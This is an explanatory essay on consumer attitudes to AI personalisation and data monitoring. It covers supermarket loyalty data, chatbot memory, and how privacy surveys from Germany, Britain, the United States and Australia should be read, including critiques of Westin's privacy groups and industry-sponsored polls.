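# Public attitudes to AI personalisation and monitoring, and what surveys of consumer comfort show

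## How personalised service uses data, and what a survey can ask about it

Personalisation means automatically tailoring a service, message or price to one person, using data about them. Shops tailor discounts, streaming services tailor recommendations, and AI assistants tailor their answers. Personalisation depends on monitoring, which means recording what people do, where they are or who they are, whether or not they get a service in return. Many people tell pollsters that they like the tailored service, and companies often cite such answers as proof that customers accept the data collection behind it. A common version of this argument, the tradeoff claim, is that people knowingly give up data because they judge the benefit worth it. Whether survey answers support that claim depends on what respondents knew and exactly what researchers asked them.

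### From the till to the offer

In April 2026 Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain, began testing an AI assistant in its shopping app, according to the company announcement in Retail IT Insights' *Tesco Launches Large-Scale Colleague Trial Of New AI Assistant* (2026). Tesco invited around 280,000 employees to try it and planned to offer it to all customers later in the year. The assistant uses the customer's shopping history and preferences to suggest recipes in conversation and help fill a basket. LBC, a British radio station, reported Tesco as saying that information from its loyalty scheme, Clubcard, would also let the assistant advise people on what they may already have in the cupboard or fridge.

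When a customer asks for a cheap vegetarian dinner and sees a recipe, a basket and perhaps a discount, the service is drawing on data recorded much earlier. When a shopper presents a Clubcard, Tesco stores the time and place of the purchase, the total and every item, according to the University of Bristol's *Instructions to download your ClubCard data from Tesco*. Tesco's *Privacy and cookies policy* (2026) also lists what the customer clicks on in the app, the order and time of each scan on a handheld scanner, where and when a phone joined the store's Wi-Fi, and whether the customer opened a marketing email. Tesco records answers to customer surveys too. Shoppers can see some of this collection, since they hand over the card and the app requests permission before using location data, but they would not notice most of it.

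Tesco then sorts customers into "behavioural segments" based on their own purchases and browsing and those of similar households. The segments help it estimate how likely someone is to do a top-up shop, look for promotions or buy online. It also gets estimates of a customer's age and affluence, and of whether there are children in the home, from a data company called Sagacity. Customers can ask to see the personal data Tesco holds on them, but they don't see these estimates during an ordinary shopping trip.

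Hazem Salem, a shopper in Oregon, used a state privacy law to obtain the 62-page profile that the grocery chain Kroger held on him. Consumer Reports' *Inside Kroger's Secret Shopper Profiles* compared it with the facts. The profile described him as a woman with a high school degree, a household of two and an income of about $66,000. Salem is a man and a graduate engineer, with a family of three and a six-figure income. One file cannot show how common such errors are, but they could affect which offers a shopper receives. Kroger told Consumer Reports that it may use demographic data to filter who gets which offers, although past purchases count for most.

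Tailoring is the step the customer sees. Tesco combines the segments with other information, such as the customer's local store, to pick offers. The Grocer, a British trade magazine, quotes a distinction between "thank and reward" offers, for products the customer would very probably buy again anyway, and "stretch" offers, which aim to change behaviour by bringing shoppers back sooner, moving them to a premium product or winning them from a competitor. Both arrive as money off, so the shopper cannot easily tell from the coupon which kind it is.

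Tesco also uses the data outside the shopping trip. In October 2026 its advertising arm launched a platform on which brands can book and measure their own advertising (Retail Times, *Tesco Media unveils new ad platform, shoppable formats and smarter in-store media*, 2026). A household that has bought coffee with a Clubcard may see a coffee advertisement on a streaming service such as ITVX, though Tesco states that it does not give the streaming service customers' names or purchases. Tesco Insurance uses Clubcard data to calculate scores, including one for how likely a customer is to pay back money. The company promises to use the scores only to lower prices, never to raise them or to refuse an application. The FTC, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, reported in January 2025 that some firms sell pricing tools that can draw on a similar mix of direct, inferred and third-party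 data. Its staff found that even mouse movements and products left in an online cart can affect the price a person sees.

### How chatbots use stored information

Shoppers may soon begin their requests outside the supermarket's app. Tesco is among the British launch partners for Dots, OpenAI's personal assistant, according to Business Quarter's *British retailers explore AI-powered shopping channels* (2026). This involves a second company, OpenAI, with its own data about the shopper.

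A chatbot's language model produces each reply from the text it receives. This text includes the user's message and a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation and the user does not normally see. According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), deployed chatbots typically personalise by adding information about the user to that prompt. The model itself can therefore be the same for every user.

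In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) used two kinds of personalisation in an experiment at Google DeepMind. For one group of participants, a Gemini model turned the answers to a long questionnaire into a short description of the person. For example, a score of four out of five became "often stays on task". For another group, the researchers summarised the conversations so far at the end of each day and put the summary into the next day's prompt. A shopping assistant's prompt could similarly include a line such as "usually buys oat milk, has two children, looks for promotions".

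Commercial chatbots collect this material more widely. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. According to another OpenAI help page, relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones". OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that now goes through many conversations and writes the memories without waiting for a request to remember something. Users can read and correct a summary, and sometimes see a list of sources beneath a reply. OpenAI warns that both may be incomplete.

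*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 stored memories from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who donated their data. In 96% of cases, the study detected no explicit request to store anything. Psychological information, such as a fear or a goal, appeared in 52% of the memories, and personal data as defined by European law appeared in 28%. Most memories were accurate in the sense that they rested directly on the user's own context. So these users had largely supplied the information, but they had seldom decided that ChatGPT should keep it. The percentages are a poor guide to all users today, because the participants were volunteers, nearly three-quarters of them men, and their data predate OpenAI's 2026 memory system.

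### Four things a person can have an attitude to

Someone who says they like personalisation may mean the result they received, the service in general, the data practice (a specific way of collecting, inferring, keeping, sharing or using personal data), or the company and the rules that govern it. One shopper could give all of the answers below.

| What the attitude is about | Sample question | Answer |
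|---|---|---|
| The result received | Was the discount you got this week useful to you? | Yes |
| The service in general | Should supermarket apps offer discounts tailored to each shopper? | Yes |
| The data practice | Is it acceptable for the supermarket to obtain estimates of your age and affluence from another company and add them to your record? | No |
| The company or the rules | Do you trust the supermarket to keep to its privacy policy? | Yes |

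She can want the discount and reject the estimate of her affluence without contradicting herself. Suppose the discount was for nappies, which she buys every week. She is glad to have saved money, but the supermarket could have chosen the discount from her purchase history alone. She can also trust the supermarket to follow its policy while disliking what the policy allows.

We can infer from her "yes" about the discount that she approves of the data practice only if we assume that the discount depended on that practice, that she knew this, and that she thought the exchange worthwhile. These assumptions are sometimes reasonable. A person who has carried a loyalty card for twenty years surely knows that the shop keeps some record of her purchases. Her pleasure in the coupons is modest evidence that she does not much mind this, but it is hardly evidence of how she feels about Sagacity or television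 advertising.

Industry surveys often ask about the service but not the data it uses. The Grocer's *Loyalty schemes trump AI as most valued supermarket technology* reports research for the trade press in which loyalty schemes and personalised offers ranked highest. In Which?'s *How AI and tech are changing in-store supermarket shopping*, 42% of the British consumer organisation's members who responded wanted more apps that show where to find a product in the store. Such an app can work with a map of the shelves and hardly any personal data. Researchers who ask people to rate the service and the data use separately can measure the difference between the two ratings, called the acceptability gap.

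### What endorsement would require

Here, a survey answer counts as endorsement of a data practice only if the respondent was asked about that practice, approved of it, understood it, and could realistically have refused it.

Consumers often may not know what data companies collect or how they use it. Many of the Kroger shoppers who spoke to Consumer Reports did not know that the chain collected such information. The Markup (2023), a technology news site, quoted the view that the average consumer thinks of a loyalty programme as a way to save a few dollars on groceries. Neither source measured how common this is. Tesco does publish its practices in fairly plain language, and it expects Sagacity to have told people about the sharing when collecting their data. Even when a company publishes this information, a researcher still has to find out whether respondents know it.

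The standard need not require detailed knowledge, which few people have even of how their bank or their doctor's surgery handles data. A shopper who knows roughly which data the company uses, why, and who else receives it knows enough to approve or disapprove.

The alternative is also a matter of degree. Tesco lets customers opt out of marketing, of advertisements for other brands and of custom audiences, the groups of customers it assembles for advertising on other platforms. They can also object to other uses. These are real choices, but a customer who does nothing stays in, whether from approval, ignorance or lack of time. Tesco bases its personalisation mainly on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that allows a company to use data without consent if the person's rights do not outweigh its reasons. It asks for consent for some things, such as cookies, but for much of the rest there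 is no consent to interpret.

Consumer Reports warns that opting out of data sharing in the United States almost always involves a trade-off, which may include losing access to a loyalty programme. People who want control over their data but believe they can't have it, an attitude researchers call resignation, may therefore behave just like people who approve of data sharing.

### Reading a survey result

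Survey results also depend on who answers. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because the researchers draw addresses at random from a national list. A volunteer panel consists of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for small payments. Panels are cheap and quick, and they work well enough for many subjects. They have a particular weakness in surveys about privacy, because everyone on the panel has already agreed to give a company personal information in return for a reward, and people who would never do so are left out.

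Researchers can set quotas so that a panel sample matches the population on a few traits. Kirk and colleagues originally recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and matched their British and American samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The whole sample still leaned towards white, Western and English-speaking people.

Weighting makes a similar correction afterwards. Suppose half the adults in a population are under 45, but a sample of 1,000 has 700 younger and 300 older people. If 60% of the younger and 30% of the older respondents are comfortable with a practice, the raw figure is 51%. Weighting the two age groups equally lowers it to 45%. Weighting cannot correct for differences that the weights leave out. If panel members of every age are more relaxed about data than other people their age, the weighted figure will still be too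 high.

The margin of error describes the uncertainty that comes from questioning a random sample instead of everybody. For a simple random sample of $n$ people in which a share $p$ gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way; for a subgroup of 200 it is about 7. Unequal weights widen it somewhat, and in the example above they make the 1,000 interviews only as precise as about 840 equally weighted ones. The formula assumes random selection, so a margin printed beside a volunteer-panel result relies on further assumptions about how the volunteers resemble everyone else. The margin never includes error caused by a misleading question.

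Comfort questions ask how comfortable, happy or willing people are about a service or a use of data, often by asking them to agree or disagree with a statement. Some people tend to agree with statements whatever their content, which can raise the share who appear comfortable. A statement such as "I am happy for shops to use my data to give me better offers" also ties the data use to a benefit, so someone who agrees may be thinking mainly of the offers.

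All these answers are stated preferences, meaning what people say they want or would do. Kirk and colleagues also measured a stated preference when they asked participants the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each AI model, since nobody had to pay. A revealed preference is one inferred from an actual choice. The two can differ, as in the privacy paradox, the reported mismatch between people's concern about privacy and their readiness to disclose data.

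Choices are useful evidence because people give something up to make them, but they also need interpreting. According to Consumer Reports, more than 95% of Kroger's customer transactions involve a loyalty card, which is strong evidence that shoppers prefer having the card, on the terms offered, to going without it. Kroger told Salem that it may have sent his data to more than 50 companies, including two tobacco firms. He had no separate choice about that at the till, so his use of the card doesn't show whether he would have agreed to it.

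## Surveys that ask separately about services and data collection

A survey can ask separately about the service and the data collection that a loyalty card combines. In autumn 2019, a team led from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin asked people in Germany, Great Britain and the United States to rate services and data use separately. People accepted the services more readily than the data use, a difference the team called the "acceptability gap" when it published the results in 2021.

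### What people accepted in 2019

The polling company Dalia Research surveyed online 1,065 people in Germany, 1,092 in Great Britain and 1,059 in the United States, all aged 18 to 65. It used quotas and weights to match each sample to the population by age, gender and education, but the people who answered may still have been more relaxed about data than others like them.

Respondents used a four-step scale, from "not acceptable at all" to "very acceptable", to rate personalised services, kinds of personal information (such as gender or political views) and kinds of recorded data (such as location history). The table gives the share who chose one of the two favourable answers.

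| Item rated | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored shopping recommendations | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Tailored film and music recommendations | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| Tailored search results | 63% | 60% | 71% |
| Recording purchase history | 44% | 47% | 51% |
| Recording videos watched | 44% | 52% | 62% |

People objected more strongly to some other kinds of data. In Germany 69% found it unacceptable for websites and apps to record and use their location history, as did 57% in Great Britain and 55% in the United States. The figures for browsing and search history were 63%, 58% and 53%. Most Germans and Britons (61% each) and about half of Americans (51%) also rejected personalised political advertising, and roughly half of Germans and Britons rejected personalised news.

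The rows on shopping make the most informative comparison, because a shop's recommendations commonly draw on what the customer bought before. In Germany, 77% accepted the recommendations and 44% accepted the recording of purchases, so at least 33% accepted the recommendations but not the recording. The equivalent minimum was 35% in Great Britain and 38% in the United States. A survey that asked only about shopping recommendations would therefore have counted at least a third of people in each country as accepting them, without showing that these people did not accept the recording of their purchases.

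### Calculating one person's gap

The researchers also calculated a gap for each respondent. If $\bar{S}_i$ is the average rating that person $i$ gave to the services and $\bar{D}_i$ the average rating she gave to the data, her gap is

$$G_i = \bar{S}_i - \bar{D}_i.$$

The four answers can be scored from 1 to 4. An invented respondent, Anna, gives shopping and film recommendations 4 each, search results 3, a tailored news feed 2 and political advertising 1, an average of 2.8. For the data, she gives purchase history and videos watched 3 each, browsing history 2, and location history and records of whom she writes to 1 each. This averages 2.0, so her gap is 0.8.

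The team calculated a second gap in the same way, replacing recorded data with personal information. Depending on the country, 64% to 75% of respondents rated services above both information and data, 84% to 89% rated services above at least one of them, and 13% to 16% showed no gap.

These percentages count differences of any size, so careless answering alone would produce some gaps. If the order of each person's three averages were random, services would come first for a third of people and above at least one of the other two for two-thirds. The 84 to 89% who rated services above at least one is therefore less remarkable than it looks, but the 64 to 75% who rated services highest is about twice what chance would give. The median rating for services was higher than those for information and data by between a sixth and a quarter of the scale, with the largest difference in Germany.

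The percentage of people with a gap also depends partly on which items the questionnaire includes. If the researchers had asked Anna about only two kinds of data, her purchases and the videos she watched, her data average would be 3.0 and her gap would be −0.2, even though her opinions were the same. If they had left out political advertising instead, her gap would grow to 1.25. The real list of data included the content of emails and messages, which a supermarket doesn't need in order to recommend groceries. Low ratings for such items pull the data average down, whatever people think of the data that shops actually use. Comparing shopping recommendations with purchase history avoids this problem because it involves no averaging.

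### How the three questions differed

The wording of the service question weakens even that comparison. The question was how acceptable it was for websites to "collect and use data about you and your past online activities" in order to personalise each service. Respondents who approved of shopping recommendations had therefore just read that these involve data about them. Their answers were already judgements of data use, though the use was described in general terms and alongside a benefit.

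The question about personal information was about using it for personalised advertising, so a respondent who rated the use of her marital status as unacceptable may have been objecting more to advertising than to the use of that fact. The question about recorded data was only whether web services and apps could "record and use" each type, with no mention of any benefit.

The data items named specific data and left out the benefit, so they differed from the service items in two ways. If people would have accepted the recording of purchases "to recommend products you may like", the measured gap is too large. But mentioning data in the service question may have lowered the ratings for services, in which case the gap between data use and the service alone is larger than the study found. The 2019 results do not show which effect was stronger. That would take experiments that vary one part of the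 wording at a time.

Naming a benefit does not always make people comfortable with data collection. The *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2023*, from Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), asked about systems that identify people by comparing their faces or other biometric information with a large database. It found that 60% were comfortable with the police doing this for public safety, while 60% were uncomfortable with shops doing it so that staff could recommend products. Both items described the same technique and stated a purpose, so respondents evidently thought that a product recommendation did not justify it.

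### Why people accept the service and reject the data

The Berlin team offered two explanations for the gap and did not choose between them. People may want both privacy and the service, even though the two conflict. In daily life they have to act as if they had resolved that conflict, but a questionnaire lets them express both wishes. Alternatively, people may not realise how much the services depend on their data. To support this second explanation, the team cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 74% of American respondents did not know that Facebook kept a list of their interests and traits.

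The team's own results give the second explanation some support. Only 43 to 44% of respondents in each country knew that AI arranges the posts in a social media feed. But complete ignorance cannot explain the gap, because the service question stated that websites use data about people. Respondents may not have known which data. For example, someone could know that a video site stores data about her and still be surprised that this includes her location.

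If people underestimate what they give up, the tradeoff claim fails for them because they cannot have judged the exchange knowingly. If they know what they give up and feel torn, the claim might survive, just as a customer who would rate the price of a coffee lower than the drink may still buy it willingly. This comparison is limited because the scale measured acceptability, not pleasure. People who willingly pay a price usually call it acceptable, and more than half of respondents in all three countries called the use of their browsing history unacceptable.

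People may also want the service to use less of their data. The Berlin team cited research in which recommendation systems used less personal data without giving worse recommendations. If that is feasible, a person who accepts film suggestions but rejects location tracking is asking for something a company could provide. Her two answers don't conflict, and she may be well informed.

### Australian opinion in 2026

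The 2019 survey predates the spread of chatbots, and more recent surveys use different questions. One of the most detailed is the OAIC's *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2026* (2026), for which the Social Research Centre questioned 1,504 adults in March. They came from a probability panel, a standing group recruited at random, and nearly all answered online.

In the OAIC (2026) survey of Australians, respondents could tick any of six conditions under which data collection is acceptable or choose "never feels acceptable", and 8% chose "never". The other 92% includes anyone who ticked even one condition, so it does not by itself show that Australians are very tolerant of data collection. Among respondents, 69% ticked a clear and specific purpose, 68% the option to opt in or consent, 66% collection of only the minimum necessary, and 61% the chance to opt out of anything non-essential.

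These are demands on companies, and people's approval of current practices depends on whether they think companies meet them. Few people think companies do. About one in ten Australians said that data practices are often or always fair in real life, 53% said they are sometimes fair and sometimes unfair, and 35% said they are mostly or always unfair. A company that quoted the 92% as approval of its own data collection would leave out the conditions that produced that figure.

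OAIC also asked whether particular practices were "fair and reasonable". Selling or trading personal information was considered unfair by 96% of respondents, and using it to train AI products such as chatbots by 93%. Differential pricing, which OAIC described as showing people different prices based on things like browsing history, location or past purchases, was considered unfair by 91%. The description doesn't mention discounts. People who object to differential pricing may still like personal coupons, which also lead shoppers to pay different amounts. Their reactions to actual pricing schemes are separate evidence.

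More Australians accepted targeted advertising, with 30% calling it fair to track, profile and advertise to adults using personal but not sensitive information, such as age and interests. 47% agreed that, if they must receive advertisements, they would prefer targeted and relevant ones, so at least 17% prefer targeted advertisements without regarding the tracking behind them as fair. The Berlin team found a similar gap, but the Australian survey had a better sample and included a benefit in both questions. However, its two questions had different formats. On preference, respondents said whether they agreed with a statement and could choose a neutral answer, while on fairness they judged whether the practice was fair.

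In the 2023 survey, OAIC asked what information it was fair and reasonable to give a retailer. Most respondents (80%) said yes to a name and an email address, but far fewer said yes to some of the data that supermarkets use, with 19% accepting data on how the customer uses the service and 8% accepting household composition. The question did not cover estimates bought from another company, such as those Tesco gets from Sagacity, but people who think a shop shouldn't ask about their household seem unlikely to welcome them.

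### Reading the Australian trends

OAIC repeats some questions every few years, which makes it tempting to read the differences as changes of mind.

| Australians who agreed or said yes | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting adults with non-sensitive data is fair | not available | 24% | 30% |
| I'd prefer targeted ads if I must receive ads | 48% | 53% | 47% |
| It is fair to share some data to use a service | 58% | 55% | 47% |
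| I have no choice but to accept what a service does with my data | 46% | 50% | 58% |

OAIC changed how it recruits respondents between these dates. According to OAIC (2026), everyone answered online in 2020, but 39% were recruited by telephone. In 2023 all respondents came from an online research panel, and in 2026 from the probability panel. Given the weakness of volunteer panels in privacy surveys, moving away from one may lower the measured acceptance of data sharing even if public attitudes have not changed.

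That could account for part of the fall from 55% to 47% in the share who think it fair to exchange some data for a service. But the decline had already begun between 2020 and 2023, when the sample moved towards the research panel, and the feeling of having no choice became more common over both intervals. This makes a real change more likely, though its size is uncertain. The preference for targeted advertisements rose and then fell back to about where it started.

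Part of the rise from 24% to 30% in the share calling non-sensitive targeting fair may come from a drop in "don't know" answers. In 2023, 69% called it unfair and 7% answered "don't know". In 2026, "don't know" made up no more than about 1% of answers on the questions where OAIC reports it. If the same holds for this question, about 70% still thought the practice unfair. Excluding "don't know" answers raises the 2023 share calling it fair to 26%, which reduces the rise to about 4 points. For two random samples of this size, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points before allowing for weights, so opinion has probably softened a little. The change of panel is unlikely to explain the rise, since it should have lowered the figure.

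In other cases the question changed. The share who agreed they could control what services do with their data fell from 39% in 2023 to 24% in 2026, but the 2023 statement was about having settings that allow control, while the 2026 statement was about what "most services" allow, which is harder to agree with. OAIC warns against comparing the 93% who found protecting their information important in 2026 with the 62% who agreed in 2023 that it was "a major concern in my life".

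The survey also suggests that people are more accepting of data sharing when they have a say in it. Among those who felt they had at least some control over their data, 57% thought it fair to share some in return for a service, compared with 44% of those who felt they had little or none. This is a correlation, and trusting people may be more inclined both to feel in control and to think sharing is fair. The second group is far larger, with 78% of Australians reporting very little or no real control. Most of the answers about services therefore come from people who doubt that they could refuse the data practice, and being able to refuse is one of the conditions for endorsement.

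### Comfort and worry in Britain

Two recent British surveys seem to contradict each other. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) reports that 77% of adults were comfortable with businesses using the data they collect to make better decisions and deliver services. But Which?'s *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI* reports that 71% of UK adults were worried in May 2026 about how businesses collect and use data about them.

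If both figures describe the same population, at least 48% of adults are both comfortable and worried. The samples differ, so the exact overlap is uncertain, but the two surveys would have to be badly wrong for there to be no overlap. A customer could plausibly be comfortable with a shop using sales data to stock its shelves but worried that it will sell her details.

DSIT's survey has an unusually strong sample. Between November 2025 and March 2026, it collected usable answers from 30,698 people at randomly selected addresses, with paper questionnaires available to those who did not want to answer online. The textbook margin of error for a sample this size is below one percentage point. However, about 79% of the adults invited did not take part, and some may have declined because they dislike giving information to the government.

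When DSIT changed the stated purpose to using data "to uncover patterns and trends", comfort with businesses fell from 77% to 54%. Comfort fell much less for government, from 77% to 72%, and for the public sector, from 79% to 75%. Sorting customers into segments is closer to finding patterns than to delivering a service, so the 54% is probably the better guide to opinion on personalisation. It is still a majority, which suggests that people don't always reject commercial data use when a question leaves out the benefit. But neither question specifies which data a business uses or whether it tailors anything to the individual.

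Comfort also did not amount to trust, as only 27% of adults in the same survey trusted high street retailers and supermarkets a great deal or a fair amount to keep personal data safe, compared with 75% for banks and other financial institutions. This was DSIT's first such survey, so it cannot show a trend.

Which? has asked its question for longer. The share worried about how businesses collect and use data rose from 60% in August 2023 to 63% in August 2024, 67% in August 2025 and 71% in May 2026. Each survey had around 2,000 respondents, and an 11-point rise is well beyond sampling error for random samples of that size. Which? excludes people who answer "not applicable", which could distort the trend if that group grew. The group would have had to grow by around 15 percentage points to produce the whole rise, which seems unlikely.

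Which? also asked people to explain their answers. Those who were worried about the collection and use of data most often mentioned not knowing what companies do with it, the sale of data to third parties and a lack of control. Many complained about targeted advertising. Answers to a separate question about security were mostly about fraud and data breaches. People's worries about the two subjects overlap, so news of a breach at a large retailer may raise worry about data use even when the breach has nothing to do with personalisation.

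About a quarter of adults said that they were not very worried or not at all worried. Some trusted companies to obey the law or relied on their own precautions, and their lack of worry could reflect approval. Others thought their data was too dull to matter. A further group thought data collection was unavoidable; one man wrote that there was "no point worrying". A table of results does not distinguish these resigned respondents from contented ones. Which? did not publish how many of the unworried gave each kind of reason.

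### American opinion, and differences by country and age

In 2019, Americans were the most accepting of the three publics and Germans the least. But 82% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned about their privacy, the same share as in Germany and one percentage point more than in Great Britain. Different levels of concern therefore can't explain why Americans were more accepting. The 2026 surveys don't show whether this ranking has changed, because the Australian, British and American researchers asked about different things.

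The newest American figures concern AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults from a probability panel in June and July. Of these, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, and 6% expected a positive one. The balance of opinion was more negative on privacy and data security than in any of the other 12 areas the centre asked about in 2026. But in the spring, 57% of respondents had expected AI to benefit medical research. The centre asked about privacy only in the summer, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

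The answers hardly varied with people's own use of AI. Among those who had used it many times or almost every day in the past month, 69% expected harm to privacy, compared with 68% of those who had not used it at all. Heavy users presumably find AI useful, but it is hard to treat their frequent use as a sign that they feel at ease about privacy. Still, expecting harm is different from objecting to a particular practice, and someone could expect harm and still think the service worth it.

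The effect of age varies. In the 2019 survey, acceptance of services, information use and data collection all declined with age, except among American men, whose acceptance rose slightly until about 40 and then fell. The gap in acceptance between services and data was similar at all ages. In the 2026 American survey, younger people were, if anything, more pessimistic, with 72% of those under 50 expecting AI to harm privacy, compared with 64% of those aged 65 and over. That difference is small for groups of a few hundred people, and the older group was more often unsure.

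A single question about comfort would not separate older Australians' views on targeted advertising from their views on data collection. In the OAIC's 2026 survey, 56% of people aged 50 and over preferred targeted advertisements if they had to see any, compared with 40% of younger adults. Yet the older group was more likely to regard the collection of most types of personal information as excessive or unjustified.

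## Surveys by companies that sell personalisation or privacy tools

Businesses also pay for surveys about data when they have a stake in the results, and lawmakers have long listened to those results. On 8 May 2001, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives asked five experts what opinion polls showed about privacy. *Opinion Surveys* (2001), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's transcript of the hearing, includes testimony from Alan Westin, an emeritus professor at Columbia University who had advised on 45 national privacy surveys. He offered an early and influential version of the tradeoff claim.

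### Westin's three groups

Westin told the subcommittee that Americans fell into three groups. About 25% were "privacy fundamentalists", who generally refused to exchange data for benefits and wanted laws to control companies. Another 12% were "privacy unconcerned", who in his description would give up any information for five cents off. The other 63%, about 126 million adults, were "privacy pragmatists". He said they asked what they would gain, what risks they ran, what safeguards the company offered and whether they trusted it.

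This description suited the American "notice and choice" approach to privacy, in which a company publishes its data practices and customers accept them or go elsewhere. If most people already weigh benefits against risks, informing them may be enough to protect them. Westin did not oppose all regulation. He reported that large majorities wanted legal protection for health and financial data, and that pragmatists would want legislation if they distrusted an industry. He also reported that more than three-quarters of consumers accepted businesses compiling profiles of their interests, "with proper notice and choice".

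Westin's privacy groups are based on people's opinions of how businesses and the law treat personal information, not on whether they weigh trade-offs. *Would a privacy fundamentalist sell their DNA for $1000* (Woodruff, Pihur and colleagues, 2014) describes the version he introduced in 1995. Respondents say how far they agree that consumers have lost all control over how companies collect and use personal information, that most businesses handle it properly and confidentially, and that existing laws and practices protect privacy reasonably well. Agreeing with the first statement or disagreeing with either of the others counts as a concerned answer. People who give three concerned answers are fundamentalists, those who give none are unconcerned, and everyone else is a pragmatist.

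This rule produces a lot of pragmatists. Three answers, each either concerned or not, can combine in eight ways, and six of the eight make a pragmatist. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, 75% would be pragmatists. More generally, if a share $p$ of people give a concerned answer to each question, and their three answers are unrelated, the share of pragmatists is

$$1-p^3-(1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p).$$

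With $p$ at 0.7, the formula puts 63% of people in the middle group. Answers to the three questions are probably related, so the formula does not explain Westin's figure. But it does show that most people could land in the middle group without comparing a benefit with a risk.

Chris Hoofnagle, a law scholar at Berkeley, raised this problem with the FTC after its staff used Westin's description of consumers in a report. He objected that pragmatism takes some effort, such as taking time to compare options, so nobody is "a pragmatist by default" (quoted by the privacy blogger Dissent, 2011, in *Chris Hoofnagle's comments on preliminary FTC report on protecting consumer privacy*).

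Hoofnagle and Jennifer Urban developed the criticism in *Alan Westin's Privacy Homo Economicus* (2014), using four years of nationwide telephone surveys. According to the abstract, which appears in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle & Urban Reexamine Alan Westin's Privacy Classifications of Consumers*, they found that consumers apparently knew too little about business practices and legal protections to support the idea that most are pragmatic. Lack of knowledge can also affect the scoring, since a shopper who thinks that companies are careless and control is lost, but wrongly believes that the law protects her, counts as a pragmatist because of her mistake. Hoofnagle and Urban also found that pragmatists did not act as Westin's model predicted when directly offered a service in exchange for their data.

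Woodruff and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, tested whether the labels predict what people say they would do. In early 2014 they sorted 884 Americans into the three groups, recruiting them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. At least a week later, each participant imagined three of 20 situations. In one, a marketing company offered $1,000 and free genetic testing in return for the rights to all of the person's medical records. The groups did not differ significantly in how likely they were to disclose data in any of the 20 situations, and on average a person's group explained about 2% of the variation in answers. When the researchers added specific outcomes, such as the medical data helping to find a cure for a deadly disease, the groups still did not differ significantly for any of the 74 outcomes.

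Each situation had only about 128 respondents, of whom roughly 14 were unconcerned, so the tests could have missed moderate differences. But across all the situations combined, fundamentalists gave just over half of the "not at all likely" answers and just over half of the "extremely likely" ones. If the label identified people who firmly refuse to trade data, fundamentalists should have given a much smaller share of the "extremely likely" answers. The choices were hypothetical, though, and a volunteer sample may not represent the country.

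The group sizes also varied with the sample. Woodruff and colleagues classed 49% of their Mechanical Turk participants as fundamentalists, but 38% of a sample recruited the same month from people who answer questions to read online articles. In another experiment, they replaced "companies" in the statements with the name of a specific company, such as Amazon, Visa or Walmart, and people tended to seem less concerned. Westin's general wording may therefore overstate how much people distrust the firms they use.

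People still use the three groups despite this evidence. *Against Privacy Fundamentalism in the United States*, an essay from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, calls Westin's index "a useful tool" and lists the paper by Woodruff and colleagues among its sources.

Westin himself advised legislators to examine the questions, their order, the sample and the sponsor's perspective before accepting any survey finding. The Harris Poll had carried out many of Westin's surveys, and its chairman, Humphrey Taylor, told the subcommittee that his clients included IBM and the credit bureau Equifax as well as the National Consumers League. Critics of privacy regulation also distrusted the polls. On the day of the hearing, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Surveys of Consumer Privacy Poor Foundation for Policy* (2001) announced a study by two free-market analysts who argued that polls led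 people to treat privacy as one general problem with one general solution. In their view, surveys grouped fraud, spam and security under privacy and left out the cost of regulation.

### How "neutral" became "happy"

In 2014 Yahoo, which sold advertising, published a survey of 6,000 American internet users aged 13 to 64. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) quotes its finding that about two in three people "find it acceptable or are neutral" when marketers use data about their online activity to improve advertisements. Yahoo concluded that Americans "demonstrate a willingness to share information". The trade publication WARC reported that about two-thirds of people were "happy" for marketers to use this data, although Yahoo's figure included people who were neutral.

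A neutral answer doesn't show willingness, because the person may not mind, may not understand the question or may have no opinion. If, for example, 30% had found the practice acceptable, 36% had been neutral and 34% had found it unacceptable, Yahoo could have reported that 66% were accepting or neutral. A privacy campaigner could have used the same answers to report that 70% were opposed or neutral.

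Pew Research Center, which doesn't sell advertising, got a very different result from American internet users. It found that 68% disapproved of search engines and websites tracking their behaviour to target advertisements, 28% were okay with targeted advertising, and only 4% gave neither answer. Pew included a reason in each answer, either dislike of being tracked or interest in the advertisements, which may have pushed undecided people to choose. If 28% of Yahoo's respondents had also been okay with targeted advertising, more than half of Yahoo's two-thirds would have been neutral.

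Other parts of Yahoo's survey were less encouraging for advertisers. WARC reports that 65% wanted the option of privacy controls and 58% wanted personalised content to rely on information they had provided themselves. In *People's Perceptions of Personalized Ads*, a paper with an author at Yahoo, O'Donnell and Cramer surveyed 296 people in the San Francisco Bay Area and interviewed 24. They found that people were divided, often strongly, over whether personalised advertisements were useful or invasive. In a page for advertisers, by contrast, Yahoo stated that consumers "expect more and better personalization of their digital experiences, including the ads".

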